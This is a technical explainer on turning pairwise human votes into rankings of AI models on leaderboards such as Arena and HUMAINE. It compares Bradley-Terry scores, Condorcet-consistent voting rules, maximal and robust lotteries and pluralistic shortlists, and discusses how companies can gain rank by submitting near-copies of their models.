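Weighting groups by votes cast produces a ranking that reflects the preferences of the people who happened to vote. That's reasonable if the same people will use the ranking, but it gives the most influence to the groups that vote most. In the early Arena data of Chiang and colleagues, for example, English conversations had about 15 times as much weight as Chinese ones.

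These weights also shift when a platform changes how it collects votes. Arena notes that the votes it added in May 2026, from ordinary chats, involve more coding and longer, harder prompts, so such prompts now count for more in the ranking, whether or not they should. Arena also limits how many votes it keeps on the most common prompts. This removes about 10% of all votes and reduces the influence of people who type those prompts.

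Population weights, such as HUMAINE's census weights, count each group by its share of the population, however many of its members vote. They suit a newspaper or regulator that wants to know what the public prefers, but they include people who rarely use AI. A company choosing a model for its customers should weight groups by their share of expected use, and has to decide whether to measure use in people or prompts. If a tenth of its customers send half of the prompts, they get 10% of the weight when it counts people and 50% when it counts prompts.

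Equal weights suit groups with equal standing, such as the speakers of a country's official languages, but the result depends on how the analyst divides annotators into groups. In the running example, equal weights produce a three-way tie. If the analyst splits the A-first voters into two groups by country, those voters get half of the total weight instead of a third, and A comes first.

The right weights depend on whose preferences should count, which more votes can't settle. The publisher should choose the weights before seeing the resulting ranking and print them next to it.

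### Five voting rules

Social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, has many rules for the next step. These five need only the win rate for each pair. The last column shows the result for the running example with its usual shares:

| Rule | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | Add up each model's win rates against all the others | B, A, C |
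| Copeland | Count how many rivals each model beats | Three-way tie |
| Kemeny | Find the order that agrees with the most votes | A, B, C |
| Ranked pairs | Accept majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle | A, B, C |
| Schulze | Compare the strongest chains of majorities between two models | A, B, C |

Borda's rule ranks B first because its win rates add up to 110%, compared with 105% for A and 85% for C. Copeland's rule ties all three models because each beats exactly one rival. Of the six possible orders, Kemeny's rule picks A, B, C, which agrees with 65% of the votes between A and B, 75% of those between B and C, and 40% of those between A and C, for a total of 180%. The next best order, B, C, A, reaches 170%.

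Ranked pairs accepts B over C (75%), then A over B (65%). It skips C over A (60%) because adding it would complete a cycle. Schulze's rule measures a chain of majorities by the smallest one. A beats B directly with 65%, while B can reach A only through C, and the smallest majority in that chain is C's 60% over A. So A ranks above B. The same comparison puts both A and B above C.

When three models form a cycle, Kemeny, ranked pairs and Schulze all discard the smallest majority, so sampling noise can change their result. With 100 votes per pair, A's lead over B would be smaller than C's lead over A in nearly a quarter of samples, and all three rules would then rank the models B, C, A.

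### Bradley-Terry and uneven pairs

When every pair of models is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks the models by total wins, which is the same order Borda gives. This is because a model with a higher score has a higher predicted total of wins, and at the best fit the predicted totals equal the actual ones.

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) credits this result to earlier work. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) adds that Bradley-Terry is the only statistical model of pairwise comparisons in which the win totals contain all the information about the scores. Bradley-Terry therefore ranks the models B, A, C in the running example, with B 12 Elo points ahead of A.

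Now suppose voters compare A with B ten times as often as the other two pairs. An unweighted fit puts A about 90 points ahead of B, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Most of A's votes come from the pair it wins, and B's large win over C has little effect on the fit. Showing A against B just 17% more often than the other pairs would be enough to put A first.

Inverse weighting, which Arena uses, corrects this. With 1,000 votes on A against B and 100 on each other pair, each A–B vote counts as a tenth of a vote. B then has 110 weighted wins and A has 105, so B is first again.

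LMArena has published its code for this in a free package called Arena-Rank. Like other kinds of reweighting, this method makes the results less precise. When LMArena improved the method in July 2025, the confidence intervals widened and more models tied.

The other four rules don't need this correction as long as the analyst measures majorities as shares of votes rather than vote counts, because comparing a pair more often then only makes its win rate more precise.

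### When the majority's favourite comes second

Bradley-Terry can also fail to put a Condorcet winner first, as an earlier example showed, and this can happen even if every voter is consistent. Suppose 50% of voters rank three other models a, b, c, another 1% rank them a, c, b, and the remaining 49% rank them b, c, a. Model a beats each rival with 51% of the votes, so it is the Condorcet winner. But b beats c with 99%, so b's win rates add up to 148%, against 102% for a, and both Borda and Bradley-Terry put b first. The fitted scores put b 120 points ahead of a, which implies that b wins two thirds of its votes against a, although it actually wins 49%.

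Copeland, Kemeny, ranked pairs and Schulze all put a first, because they always rank a Condorcet winner first if there is one.

Majority rule favors a, because more than half of the voters consider it the best of the three. Its lead over b also doesn't depend on c. Bradley-Terry ranks b first, but b would lose first place if the platform retired c.

The case for b is its broad support. Choosing a for everyone would give 49% of people their least favourite model, compared with only 1% if b were chosen. But rankings don't show how strongly people feel, so getting their least favourite may not matter much to them. The voters who put a first may find b almost as good as a or almost as bad as c. And if nobody would seriously consider using c, beating it 99% of the time is weak evidence for b.

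A ranking meant to show which model people prefer should therefore put model a first. A company that must give everyone the same model has better reason to choose model b, if model c is a realistic alternative.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no rule for combining voters' rankings into one overall ranking can meet all of four conditions. The rule must work for any possible set of voters' rankings. If everyone prefers A to B, it must rank A above B. The order of A and B must depend only on how voters rank those two, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. Finally, no single voter may dictate the result.

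In practice, independence is usually the condition that fails. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out that a leaderboard violates it if adding or removing a model changes the order of the others. Bradley-Terry violated it earlier, when removing C moved A ahead of B. Ranked pairs also violates it in the running example, where it ranks A above C but would rank C above A if the platform removed B.

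Arrow's theorem is about rules that must work for every possible set of votes, including those whose majorities form a cycle. If the majorities contain no cycle, ranking the models by majority meets all of Arrow's conditions. In the example with a, b and c, the majority order is a, b, c, and removing any model leaves the other two in the same order. So the theorem doesn't justify Bradley-Terry's ranking of b first. It also doesn't rule out a fair choice between two models or show that all rules are equally flawed, and it doesn't apply to methods that choose by lottery or name several winners.

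### Two groups agree, but the combined ranking doesn't

Another conflict between desirable properties is especially awkward for anyone who publishes results by group. Suppose everyone in the running example is in one age group, and that in a second age group of the same size, 55% rank the models A, C, B; 25% rank them C, B, A; and 20% rank them B, C, A.

| Pair | First age group | Second age group | Both |
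|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 65% | 55% | 60% |
| B over C | 75% | 20% | 47.5% |
| C over A | 60% | 45% | 52.5% |

Ranked pairs, Kemeny and Schulze all put A first in both age groups. But when the analyst combines the two groups' votes, C beats both A and B with 52.5%, so it becomes the Condorcet winner and all three rules put it first.

Lanctot and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on voting rules, call the missing property population consistency, which means that if two separate groups of voters agree on a winner, the combined group should choose the same winner. They cite a proof that no deterministic rule can both have this property and always rank a Condorcet winner first. Borda has this property because a model with the most wins in each group also has the most wins overall.

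The conflict can arise only if at least one group has no Condorcet winner. If A beats every rival in both groups, it also beats them in the combined votes. A publisher who uses ranked pairs should therefore check each group for a cycle before printing the lists side by side.

### Near-copies of a model

Companies often release several versions of a model at once. On 5 March 2026, for example, Arena added both gpt-5.4 and gpt-5.4-high to its text ranking. Even if voters can hardly tell two versions apart, adding the second can change the order of the other models.

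Suppose the company behind A adds near-copies of it to the running example. Voters split evenly between A and its copies, and every copy does as well as A against B and C. The table shows which model comes first if every pair meets equally often:

| Rule | No copies | One copy of A | Two copies of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda, Bradley-Terry | B | A | A and C tie |
| Copeland | Three-way tie | C | C |
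| Kemeny | A | A | C |
| Ranked pairs, Schulze | A | A | A |

One copy is enough to put A first under Bradley-Terry, because B now faces two models that beat it 65% of the time. The company can therefore take first place without improving its model. But each copy also helps C, which beats every copy of A, and with a second copy C catches up with A. Of these five rules, Lanctot and colleagues list only ranked pairs and Schulze as unaffected by copies.

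Submitting copies of a model can also help a company by luck, even if everyone has the same tastes and Bradley-Terry is exactly right. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that each copy gets its own votes, and the company benefits from whichever copy does best. If ten companies each submit one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them submits five copies, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or about 36%.

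The researchers simulated votes using Arena's scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true quality. Adding a single copy moved some models up seven places or more. The gains were larger in categories with 30 or fewer votes per pair, and for models with scores close to those of several others. Changing the voting rule wouldn't remove this advantage, which shrinks only as votes accumulate, because every rule relies on the same noisy votes.

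Hays and colleagues' remedy is to ask each company to rank its own models in advance. A model's score then can't exceed that of any model its company ranked higher. Because the company has to choose its best copy before seeing the votes, it can't pick the one that got lucky. But a company may rank its models wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, and more votes wouldn't correct the error. Hays and colleagues therefore suggest a version that applies a company's ranking only where the models' confidence intervals overlap.

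### Which rule to use

According to *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025), even social choice theorists disagree about which rule is best, and voters often support whichever rule helps their favourite candidate. Companies with models on a leaderboard have the same incentive, so the publisher should choose the rule before collecting votes.

Ranked pairs and Schulze seem the best choices for the top of a public leaderboard. Both rank a Condorcet winner first, are unaffected by near-copies of a model, and are quick to compute. Kemeny's rule is impractical for long lists, because even ten models have 3.6 million possible orders.

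Ranked pairs and Schulze work best with a reliable win rate for every pair of models, which large leaderboards don't have. Bradley-Terry can estimate the missing win rates from the models' results against other opponents. A sensible compromise is to use Bradley-Terry for the full list and ranked pairs for a handful of leading models, after collecting enough votes on every pair among them.

### Soft Condorcet Optimization

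Another approach tries to respect majorities even when many pairs have few or no votes. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, give each model i a rating θ_i within a fixed range, such as 0 to 100, and choose the ratings that minimise

Σ N(i, j)/(1 + exp(θ_i − θ_j))

Here N(i, j) is the number of votes for i over j, and the sum covers every pair in both directions. A vote for i over j adds almost nothing to the sum if i's rating is far above j's, 0.5 if the ratings are equal, and almost 1 if i's rating is far below j's. When the ratings are far apart, the sum is close to the number of votes that contradict the ranking, which is what Kemeny's rule minimises. In the running example, both methods give the order A, B, C.

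Bradley-Terry's penalty for a contradicted vote has no upper limit, so it can't rate a model far above another that often beats it. The new method caps the penalty at one point per vote. A Condorcet winner is a model that gets more votes than each opponent when the two are compared. Against each opponent, raising the winner's rating lowers the penalty on each vote for it by the same amount as it raises the penalty on each vote against it. Because more votes are for it than against it, the total penalty falls. The best set of ratings therefore gives the Condorcet winner the highest rating allowed.

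In the researchers' example, two voters rank the models A, B, C, and three rank them C, A, B. C beats each of the other models by three votes to two, but A wins 7 of its 10 comparisons and C wins only 6. Elo ratings therefore put A first, while the new method puts C first.

It also did well on PrefLib, an archive of real elections and other rankings. In 865 cases with up to ten options, its order was close to Kemeny's. For each number of options, an average of at most 4.3% of pairs were reversed. It ranked the Condorcet winner first in 92–100% of cases with up to 500 options but in only 56% of larger ones, probably because the search can get stuck before it finds the best ratings.

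In simulated tournaments with 20 players, the method came closer to the true order than the alternatives when at least 59% of pairs had never played each other. In unseen games of Diplomacy, a board game for seven players, it put an average of 8.10 of the 21 pairs of players in the wrong order, compared with 8.34 for both Elo and Copeland. This small gain may be slightly overstated, because 8.10 was the lowest point on the test games before the error began to rise again.

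None of these tests used people's votes on AI models, so the method's value for leaderboards remains unproven. Its ratings can't replace Bradley-Terry scores for predicting win rates, because Lanctot and colleagues designed them only to rank models.

### Whether training on votes respects majorities

Developers also fit Bradley-Terry scores when they train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators choose between two answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns from their choices to score answers, and developers train the AI model to produce high-scoring answers. Because these scores rank answers in Borda's order, they can fail to put a Condorcet winner first. Xiao and colleagues asked why RLHF works well anyway.

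Their explanation is that developers usually pay only one person to judge each pair of answers. Every win rate is then 0% or 100%, so adding up an answer's win rates (Borda) gives the same order as counting the rivals it beats (Copeland). Xiao and colleagues prove that if exactly one annotator judges each pair, the scores put any Condorcet winner first and reproduce the majority order if there is no cycle.

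But in this result, the "majority" on each pair is a single person's vote. If a different randomly chosen voter judged each pair in the example with a, b and c, model a would beat both rivals only 26% of the time (0.51 × 0.51), while b would beat both 49% of the time. The theorem shows that the scores are consistent with the votes collected, but those votes may not reflect what most people prefer.

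The condition doesn't hold for leaderboards, where many people vote on the same two models and close rivals have win rates near 50%. For data with several votes per pair, Xiao and colleagues also suggest replacing the votes on each pair with one vote for the majority's choice before fitting the scores. In the example, a then ranks first. On a leaderboard, though, this method would treat a 51% win rate the same as a 99% win rate, so noise in close pairs would have a large effect.

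A follow-up, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), shows why a publisher should want a stronger guarantee than reproducing the majority order when there is no cycle. In its example, one answer beats three others, and those three form a cycle. No complete majority order exists, so a method with only the weaker guarantee can fail to rank the winner first. The paper's stronger method also guarantees first place to a Condorcet winner (an answer that beats every other), even when the remaining answers form a cycle.

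### Different voters, identical win rates

All of these rules are limited because they use only the combined win rates. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* illustrates this with two electorates choosing among six models. In the divided electorate, 60% of voters rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f, and 40% rank them in the opposite order. The mixed electorate has ten groups of equal size, each with its own order. In both electorates, every model gets 60% of the votes against each model later in the alphabet, so any rule based only on win rates produces the same ranking for both.

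If people try the top three models, a, b and c, everyone in the mixed electorate will find their favourite, but 40% of the divided electorate will find only their three least favourite models. Those 40% like model f best, while everyone in the mixed electorate ranks it fourth. Moving f into the top three would therefore help many people in the divided electorate and nobody in the mixed one, but a publisher can't tell which electorate it has without knowing which votes came from the same person or group.

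## Naming a set of models instead of one winner

A publisher can name several models instead of a single winner, and researchers have proposed two main ways to do this. A maximal lottery gives each model a probability of being chosen, calculated from the pairwise win rates. A pluralistic leaderboard fills its top places so that every large faction of annotators likes at least one of the models there.

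### Maximal lotteries

In a simple game, two players each secretly choose a model, and the player whose model wins the majority vote collects the margin of victory from the other. In the running example, a player who always chose A would lose 0.20 a round to an opponent who chose C. Always choosing B would lose 0.30 to A, and always choosing C would lose 0.50 to B. But a player who chooses at random, with the right probabilities, can avoid losing on average whatever the opponent chooses.

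The game is zero-sum, because one player's gain is the other's loss, and symmetric, because both players have the same options. A theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann from 1928 guarantees that such a game has a safe strategy, and that strategy is a maximal lottery. If p_i is the probability of choosing model i, and m_ij is the margin of i over j, the probabilities must satisfy

Σ_i p_i m_ij ≥ 0 for every model j.

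With a, b and c as the probabilities for A, B and C, the player in the running example has to break even against each model:

- Against A: 0.20c = 0.30b
- Against B: 0.30a = 0.50c
- Against C: 0.50b = 0.20a

The only solution whose weights add up to 100% gives A 50%, B 20% and C 30%. B gets the least weight, although Bradley-Terry ranks it first.

The weights therefore don't measure quality. In a cycle of three, each model's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two, so B's weight is small because A and C are the closest pair. Suppose a quarter of the A-first voters (10% of all voters) changed their order from A, B, C to A, C, B. B's share of the vote against C would fall from 75% to 65%, but its weight would rise from 20% to 25%. A company that read the weights as a measure of quality could conclude that its model had improved when some voters had ranked it lower and none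 had ranked it higher.

Maximal lotteries have two properties that the rules for single rankings can't combine. First, if two groups of voters have the same lottery, combining the groups leaves it unchanged. Second, if a company adds near-copies of its model, the model and its copies split the model's original weight, in proportions that depend on the votes between them, and the other models' weights don't change. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) proves that, under mild conditions, maximal lotteries are the only method with both properties. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the proof to the standard setting with a finite number of voters. It also notes that there is exactly one maximal lottery if an odd number of voters each rank all the options.

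The guarantee about combining groups applies only when the two groups' lotteries match exactly. In the earlier example, where ranked pairs puts A first in both age groups, the lottery gives A 50% in one group and 100% in the other, so the guarantee doesn't apply. In the combined votes, C is the Condorcet winner, so the lottery gives C 100%.

### A shortlist, a routing rule or a tie-break

A publisher can list every model with a positive weight and leave out the weights themselves. This shortlist is usually small. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with up to 30 options in which, on average, fewer than four had positive weight. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the weight and is the only model on the shortlist.

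The shortlist is a poor guide to near-ties because a model that beat every rival with 51% of the votes would get all the weight, just like one that beat them with 90%. A publisher should therefore resample the votes and report how often each model makes the shortlist.

A company could also use the percentages to route requests, sending half to A, a fifth to B and the rest to C. Or it could draw one model at random, as a tie-break, and use it for everything. Brandl and colleagues argue that people accept lotteries more easily for small, repeated decisions, such as where coworkers have lunch, than for a single important one. Someone choosing a model for a hospital would struggle to defend a random draw.

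Even for repeated decisions, random routing may not please people more than a single model would. The table shows which model voters in the running example would get:

| Method | Favourite | Second choice | Least favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| B for everyone | 35% | 40% | 25% |
| Random routing by the lottery | 34.5% | 31% | 34.5% |
| Each person chooses | 100% | 0% | 0% |

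Using B for everyone gives slightly more people their favourite than the lottery does, and far fewer people their least favourite. The lottery guarantees only that, on average, no single model would beat it in a majority vote. Most of the benefit of naming several models comes from letting people choose among them.

### Robust lotteries

A maximal lottery can also change abruptly when the mix of voters changes. In the earlier example with English and Spanish speakers, A beats B and B beats C with 80% of the vote in both groups, but the groups disagree about A and C. If 49% of voters are English speakers, the lottery gives A and C a probability of 49.5% each and B 1%. If 51% are, it gives A 100%.

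Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose robust lotteries, which guard against such shifts. The analyst sets a radius ρ between 0 and 1, the largest share of the voters that might move from some groups to others. For each possible lottery, the method finds its worst average margin against any model under any mix within that radius, then picks the lottery whose worst margin is best. In symbols, it chooses p to maximise

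min over w, min over j, of Σ_k w_k Σ_i p_i m_ij^(k),

where w_k is the share of group k and m_ij^(k) is the margin of i over j within that group.

A radius of 0 gives the ordinary maximal lottery. A radius of 1 allows any mix, including one in which every voter belongs to the same group, so the method maximises the result for the worst-served group. For the running example, the robust lotteries are:

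| Radius | A | B | C | Guaranteed win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 43.8% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 16.7% |

The guarantee can't exceed 50%, because every lottery ties with itself. It falls as the radius grows, because a larger radius allows worse mixes of voters. At a radius of 0.1, the worst case for the ordinary lottery is that the share of B-first voters rises from 35% to 45% and the share of C-first voters falls by the same amount. The ordinary lottery's win rate against B would then be 42%, so the robust lottery's guarantee is less than 2 points higher.

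A radius of 1 has a larger effect. When each group compares the ordinary lottery with its own favourite model, the lottery wins 25% of the time among A-first voters, 15% among C-first voters and 10% among B-first voters, counting ties as half a win. The robust lottery wins 16.7% of the time in every group, so the worst-served group gains about 7 points and the best-served group loses about 8.

Linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints, can find a robust lottery. The unknowns are the models' weights and the guaranteed margin, and one constraint for each opponent requires the lottery's margin under the worst permitted mix to be at least that guarantee. If the radius is small enough, the worst-case margin against an opponent equals the average margin over all voters minus the radius times the gap between the best and worst groups' margins. The method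 therefore penalises a lottery that does much better in some groups than in others.

The program can include other limits, such as a budget. At the prices Khalaf and colleagues used, Claude Opus 4 cost $15 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25. Sending a tenth of requests to Opus 4 and the rest to Gemini would cost, on average, more than twice as much as using Gemini alone.

Choosing the radius is harder. The researchers derive one from the sampling error in the groups' shares, and for their Arena data it would be only about 0.025. But the derivation treats the win rates within each group as known exactly, though these are usually much less certain than the shares. It also doesn't allow for real changes in who uses the models, so the analyst still has to judge how large those changes could be.

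### What happened on Arena and HUMAINE

Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on 37,109 Arena votes comparing 23 models. They grouped the votes by prompt language (English, Polish, Russian and Chinese). The ordinary maximal lottery gave all its weight to Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the largest radius, the robust lottery also included DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4.

To show how much the languages disagreed, the researchers calculated a reversal rate for each pair of models, which is the chance that two randomly drawn groups prefer different models. The five most disputed pairs had rates of 42–47%. The rate depends only on which model leads in each language and how many votes each language has, so a one-vote lead counts as much as a large one. For Gemini 2.0 Flash and Opus 4, the 54 English votes favoured Opus overall and the 32 votes in the other languages favoured Gemini, which gives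 a rate of 2 × (54/86) × (32/86) = 46.7%.

The measure can't exceed 50% when there are two sides, so these rates are close to the maximum. Chance could easily produce them. If two models are equally good in all four languages, English alone will disagree with the other three an eighth of the time. Four of the five listed pairs have this pattern. On average, 32 evenly matched pairs would produce about four such cases, and there were 253 pairs in total.

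The tests on held-out votes are better evidence. The researchers fitted lotteries to 80% of the votes and measured their win rates on the rest. As the radius grew from 0 to 1, the gap between the two win rates shrank from about 6% to 2%, and the result for the worst-served language improved. The best-served groups did somewhat worse, a decline the researchers call "modest".

However, a mix of models could do better on this test even if language made no difference. The guarantee depends on the lottery's toughest opponent, and with only about two held-out Chinese votes per pair, some opponent will usually look tough by chance. Mixing four models averages out some of this noise, which improves the worst result. Repeating the test with shuffled language labels would show how much of the gain comes from real differences between languages.

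On HUMAINE, with 15 models and voters grouped by ethnicity, the worst-served group's held-out win rate also rose with the radius. Grouping voters by age would be a more informative test, because age divided HUMAINE's voters most, and the data include it.

It is also uncertain whether robust shortlists stay short. Khalaf and colleagues prove that a lottery over relatively few models can come close to the best guarantee, but with 23 models and a tolerance of 0.1 in the margin, their formula allows more than 3,600 models, so it doesn't limit the shortlist at all. The theorem therefore adds little to the four-model shortlist, which is an encouraging result from one dataset.

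### A faction that gets nothing

Robust lotteries protect only the groups that the analyst has labelled. In the divided electorate from the end of the previous section, 60% of voters rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f and 40% rank them in reverse. Model a is the Condorcet winner, so the ordinary lottery gives it all the weight, and the 40% get their least favourite model. With the two factions labelled, a robust lottery still gives a all the weight at any radius below 0.1, because a keeps its majority under every permitted mix. At a radius of 0.2, model f gets a quarter of the weight.

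*Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Nika Haghtalab and colleagues, aims to protect such factions without labels. It uses local stability, a standard from *The Condorcet Principle for Multiwinner Elections* (2017). The top k models are locally stable if there is no other model that more than 1/k of voters prefer to all k of them. A ranking is locally stable if this holds for every k.

In the divided electorate, the top three can't be a, b and c, because 40% of voters prefer f to all three, which is over the 33.3% limit. Replacing c with f fixes this, because every voter's favourite is then on the list. As before, you can't tell from win rates alone that the list needs this change.

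Local stability protects a faction only if the list is long enough. The top two could still be a and b, because the limit for two models is 50%. For first place the limit is 100%, so the standard can't be used to choose the winner.

Local stability can also conflict with majority rule. *Coalitions, Stability, and Majority Jackpots* (2026) contrasts it with a standard under which every chosen model must beat every outsider in a majority vote. In the divided electorate, the set of a, b and c meets that standard, but the set of a, b and f doesn't, because c beats f with 60% of the vote. The majority standard makes sense for a list of the most popular models, but a list meant to offer something to people with different preferences should include f.

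### How many models are enough

Song, Nguyen and Lin (2025) proved in *A few good choices* that, for any group of annotators and any number of models, there is a shortlist of at most five models such that no majority prefers a model outside the list to every model on it. Some groups need a shortlist of at least three. According to *Condorcet Dimension and Pareto Optimality for Matchings and Beyond* (2026), it is still unknown whether three or four models are always enough.

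*An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2026) gives a simpler version of the proof. Its first step shows that some lottery over the models makes each model a "high choice" for at most 33.1% of voters. A model is a high choice for a voter who prefers it to a random draw from the lottery more than 66.9% of the time.

The next step is to draw five models from the lottery. For any voter, the chance that all five rank below some model that isn't among that voter's high choices is at most 0.669⁵, or 13.4%. Some set of five therefore leaves at most 13.4% of voters in that position. Voters who prefer a given model outside the set to all five must either be in that 13.4% or count the model among their high choices, which at most 33.1% of voters do. So at most 46.5% of voters, less than a majority, prefer that model to all five.

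Local stability is much stricter, since its limit for five models is 20%. A lower bound by Song and colleagues implies that, for every shortlist size of two or more, some electorates have no shortlist that meets the limit. With three models, nearly half the voters may prefer some outsider to all three, whichever three the publisher picks. Researchers therefore look for shortlists that come within a constant factor of the limit.

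### How a pluralistic leaderboard works

Haghtalab and colleagues adapt an algorithm from *Approximately Stable Committee Selection* (2019), which needs every voter's full ranking, so that it works with pairwise votes from a sample of users. To choose k models, it proceeds in rounds:

1. It computes a lottery over sets of k/2 models, designed so that few users would prefer any one outsider to everything in a randomly drawn set.
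2. It picks one set from that lottery. A user counts as satisfied if their favourite in this set is at least as good, in their view, as their favourite in about a quarter of the sets the lottery might have drawn. At least one set satisfies about three quarters of users, and the algorithm looks for the set that satisfies the most.
3. It sets the satisfied users aside and repeats the process for the rest, with half as many models each time.

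The unsatisfied share of users shrinks by a factor of four each round, while the number of new models only halves, so later rounds can focus on the factions that earlier rounds missed. Without estimation error, at most 8/k of users can be satisfied in the first round and still prefer a given model outside the set. The second round adds at most 4/k, the third at most 2/k, and so on, so the total is at most 16/k.

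This guarantee is 16 times looser than local stability, and it rules nothing out for lists of 16 models or fewer, because 16/k is then at least 100%. To build a full ranking, the algorithm chooses sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more models and joins them, which loosens the guarantee by another factor of four. Charikar and colleagues show that lists within 4.91/k always exist, but that bound is below 100% only for lists of five or more models. For the short lists that people would actually use, the evidence for the method comes from simulations.

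### The simulated Arena voters

Haghtalab and colleagues took the top 20 models from a public release of Arena votes and fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking to each of the 20 largest prompt categories. They then simulated voters whose rankings varied at random around one of these 20 rankings. With little variation, the top four and top five of the overall Bradley-Terry ranking both failed local stability. With moderate variation, only the top five failed, and with a lot of variation, no top set failed. The new method's rankings passed every time, as did those of a simpler version that adds one model at a time.

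Sampling error can't explain the failures, because the researchers computed the Bradley-Terry ranking from 100,000 simulated voters who each compared every pair. But the faction whose first choice was left out still had its second choice on the list. The missing model was almost certainly a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first in two categories that together held about 30% of the voters. In the larger category, the second choice was the finished version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was at the top of the list. In the other, it was a GPT-4o model.

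The new method put both versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in its top three. That satisfies local stability, but a reader looking for different models to try might prefer a list with only one. Local stability considers only the order of people's preferences, so it treats a slightly better version of a listed model the same as a model that meets a different need. A publisher could reduce this problem by choosing one version of each model before building the list.

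Each simulated voter also had one fixed ranking, whereas a real person's preferences can depend on the prompt. In the simulation, such a person counts as several voters with different tastes. A list that suits all of those voters is useful if the person can switch models, but the simulation doesn't show how many real people the Bradley-Terry list would leave dissatisfied.

Running the method on a real platform would require several votes from each person. Finding out whether someone prefers f to a, b and c can take three comparisons, all made by that same person. In one simulated run, the version with the theoretical guarantee used 39,080 people and needed a median of 24 comparisons from each. The simpler version used 74,150 people but needed a median of only 5.

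The platform also has to choose each pair of models based on a person's earlier votes, so nobody can apply the method to votes that Arena has already collected. Choosing pairs this way means that people with different tastes will see different pairs, and that imbalance can create a false cycle if someone later reuses the votes in pooled results. A platform that wants both a pluralistic list and reliable win rates should reserve some randomly chosen pairs for estimating the win rates.

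### Who decides what counts as a group

With a robust lottery, the analyst decides how to divide annotators into groups. Splitting a group into two like-minded halves makes no difference at a radius of 1, which is an advantage over giving every group equal weight in a single ranking. But adding a tiny group can change the lottery substantially. If 1% of voters in the running example formed a fourth group whose favourite was a new model D, each of the four models would get a quarter of the weight. A smaller radius or a minimum group size limits this effect.

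Local stability defines factions by their votes, so it can protect people who share a taste but no recorded trait. Unlike the portfolios of rankings discussed earlier, it also judges a list by how well it suits each person, rather than how well it matches separate votes. The publisher's choice of list length still matters, though. A faction with 8% of voters has no claim to a place in the top ten, even if it consists of everyone who speaks a particular language. A publisher with a duty to serve that group should label it and check its results directly.

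Robust lotteries are therefore suitable when the publisher knows which groups matter and has enough votes from each, while local stability is better for finding factions that nobody thought to record. Neither method has yet passed a convincing test with real voters, so for now a publisher should offer a list from either one alongside an ordinary ranking.

### When someone has to pick one model

A shortlist is most useful to people who can try the models on it. In the running example, the lottery's shortlist contains all three models, so it doesn't narrow the choice. Someone who needs one model for everybody still has to decide how much weight to give each group.

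The standards for shortlists also assume that people will find their favourite model on the list. Song and colleagues criticise this assumption for large sets, and propose comparing a model left off the list with a voter's second or third favourite on it. That would better describe someone who tries only a few of the models, but it requires a longer list. Song and colleagues can guarantee that a list of 19 models is enough to prevent a majority from preferring any omitted model to their second favourite on the list, whereas five are enough if the comparison is with their favourite.

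A shortlist saves a lot of work for a company that can run its own tests. Detecting a 60% win rate takes about 200 decisive votes per pair, so comparing all 23 models in the Arena test with each other would take about 50,600 votes from the company's users. Comparing the four on the robust shortlist would take about 1,200. The shortlist is worthwhile only if it includes the best model for those users, so the company should add any model that did well among people like them.

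## Reporting the results and choosing a model from them

In the running example, 40% of voters rank A first, 35% rank B first and 25% rank C first, and their majority preferences form a cycle. Each model is the right choice for some people, so the result to report depends on the decision it has to support.

### A model for one known group

If all the users belong to one group, the company should use that group's partially pooled estimates. Suppose they are all C-first voters, and the company has 25 of their votes on each pair. The groups in this example disagree completely, so partial pooling barely changes this group's estimates, and C's estimated win rate stays above 95% against both rivals. The company should choose C, even though the pooled Bradley-Terry ranking puts C last.

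Real groups usually differ less, so with only 25 votes per pair the company would mostly be relying on everyone else's votes.

A group can be as small as one person. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) used about 115,000 English-language Arena votes to estimate how much people differ in what they want from an answer, then simulated users choosing among ten models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model for the average user, but 53% of the simulated users had a different best model. Still, giving each user their own best model won only 55% of simulated votes against giving everyone Gemini, and 53% if the platform had to learn users' tastes from 40 earlier votes.

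Keeping Gemini and describing the user's tastes in its instructions did better, with a 68% win rate against Gemini without the description on a set of 100 prompts. Much of that gain came from users who like or dislike links. The researchers had to infer people's tastes without knowing which votes came from the same person, so some of what looks like disagreement between people may be one person wanting different things on different days. Even so, a company that knows its user well should try changing the instructions before changing the model.

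### One model for everybody

A company that has to give everyone the same model should choose the group weights and the voting rule before it sees the results. Three of the earlier sets of weights each put a different model first, so someone who saw the rankings before choosing the weights could justify any of those three models.

The company could write down a plan such as "Weight groups by their share of expected use, count ties as half a win, apply ranked pairs, and keep the current model unless the winner scores at least 53% against it." The last condition prevents a costly switch for a tiny gain. With the earlier shares for expected users, the plan selects A, which scores 75% against B and 55% against C.

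### Several models offered together

If the company can offer all three models, everyone can use their favourite. If it can afford only two, it should compare the possible shortlists:

| Models offered | Voters who get their favourite | Voters who get their second choice |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 75% | 25% |
| A and C | 65% | 35% |
| B and C | 60% | 40% |

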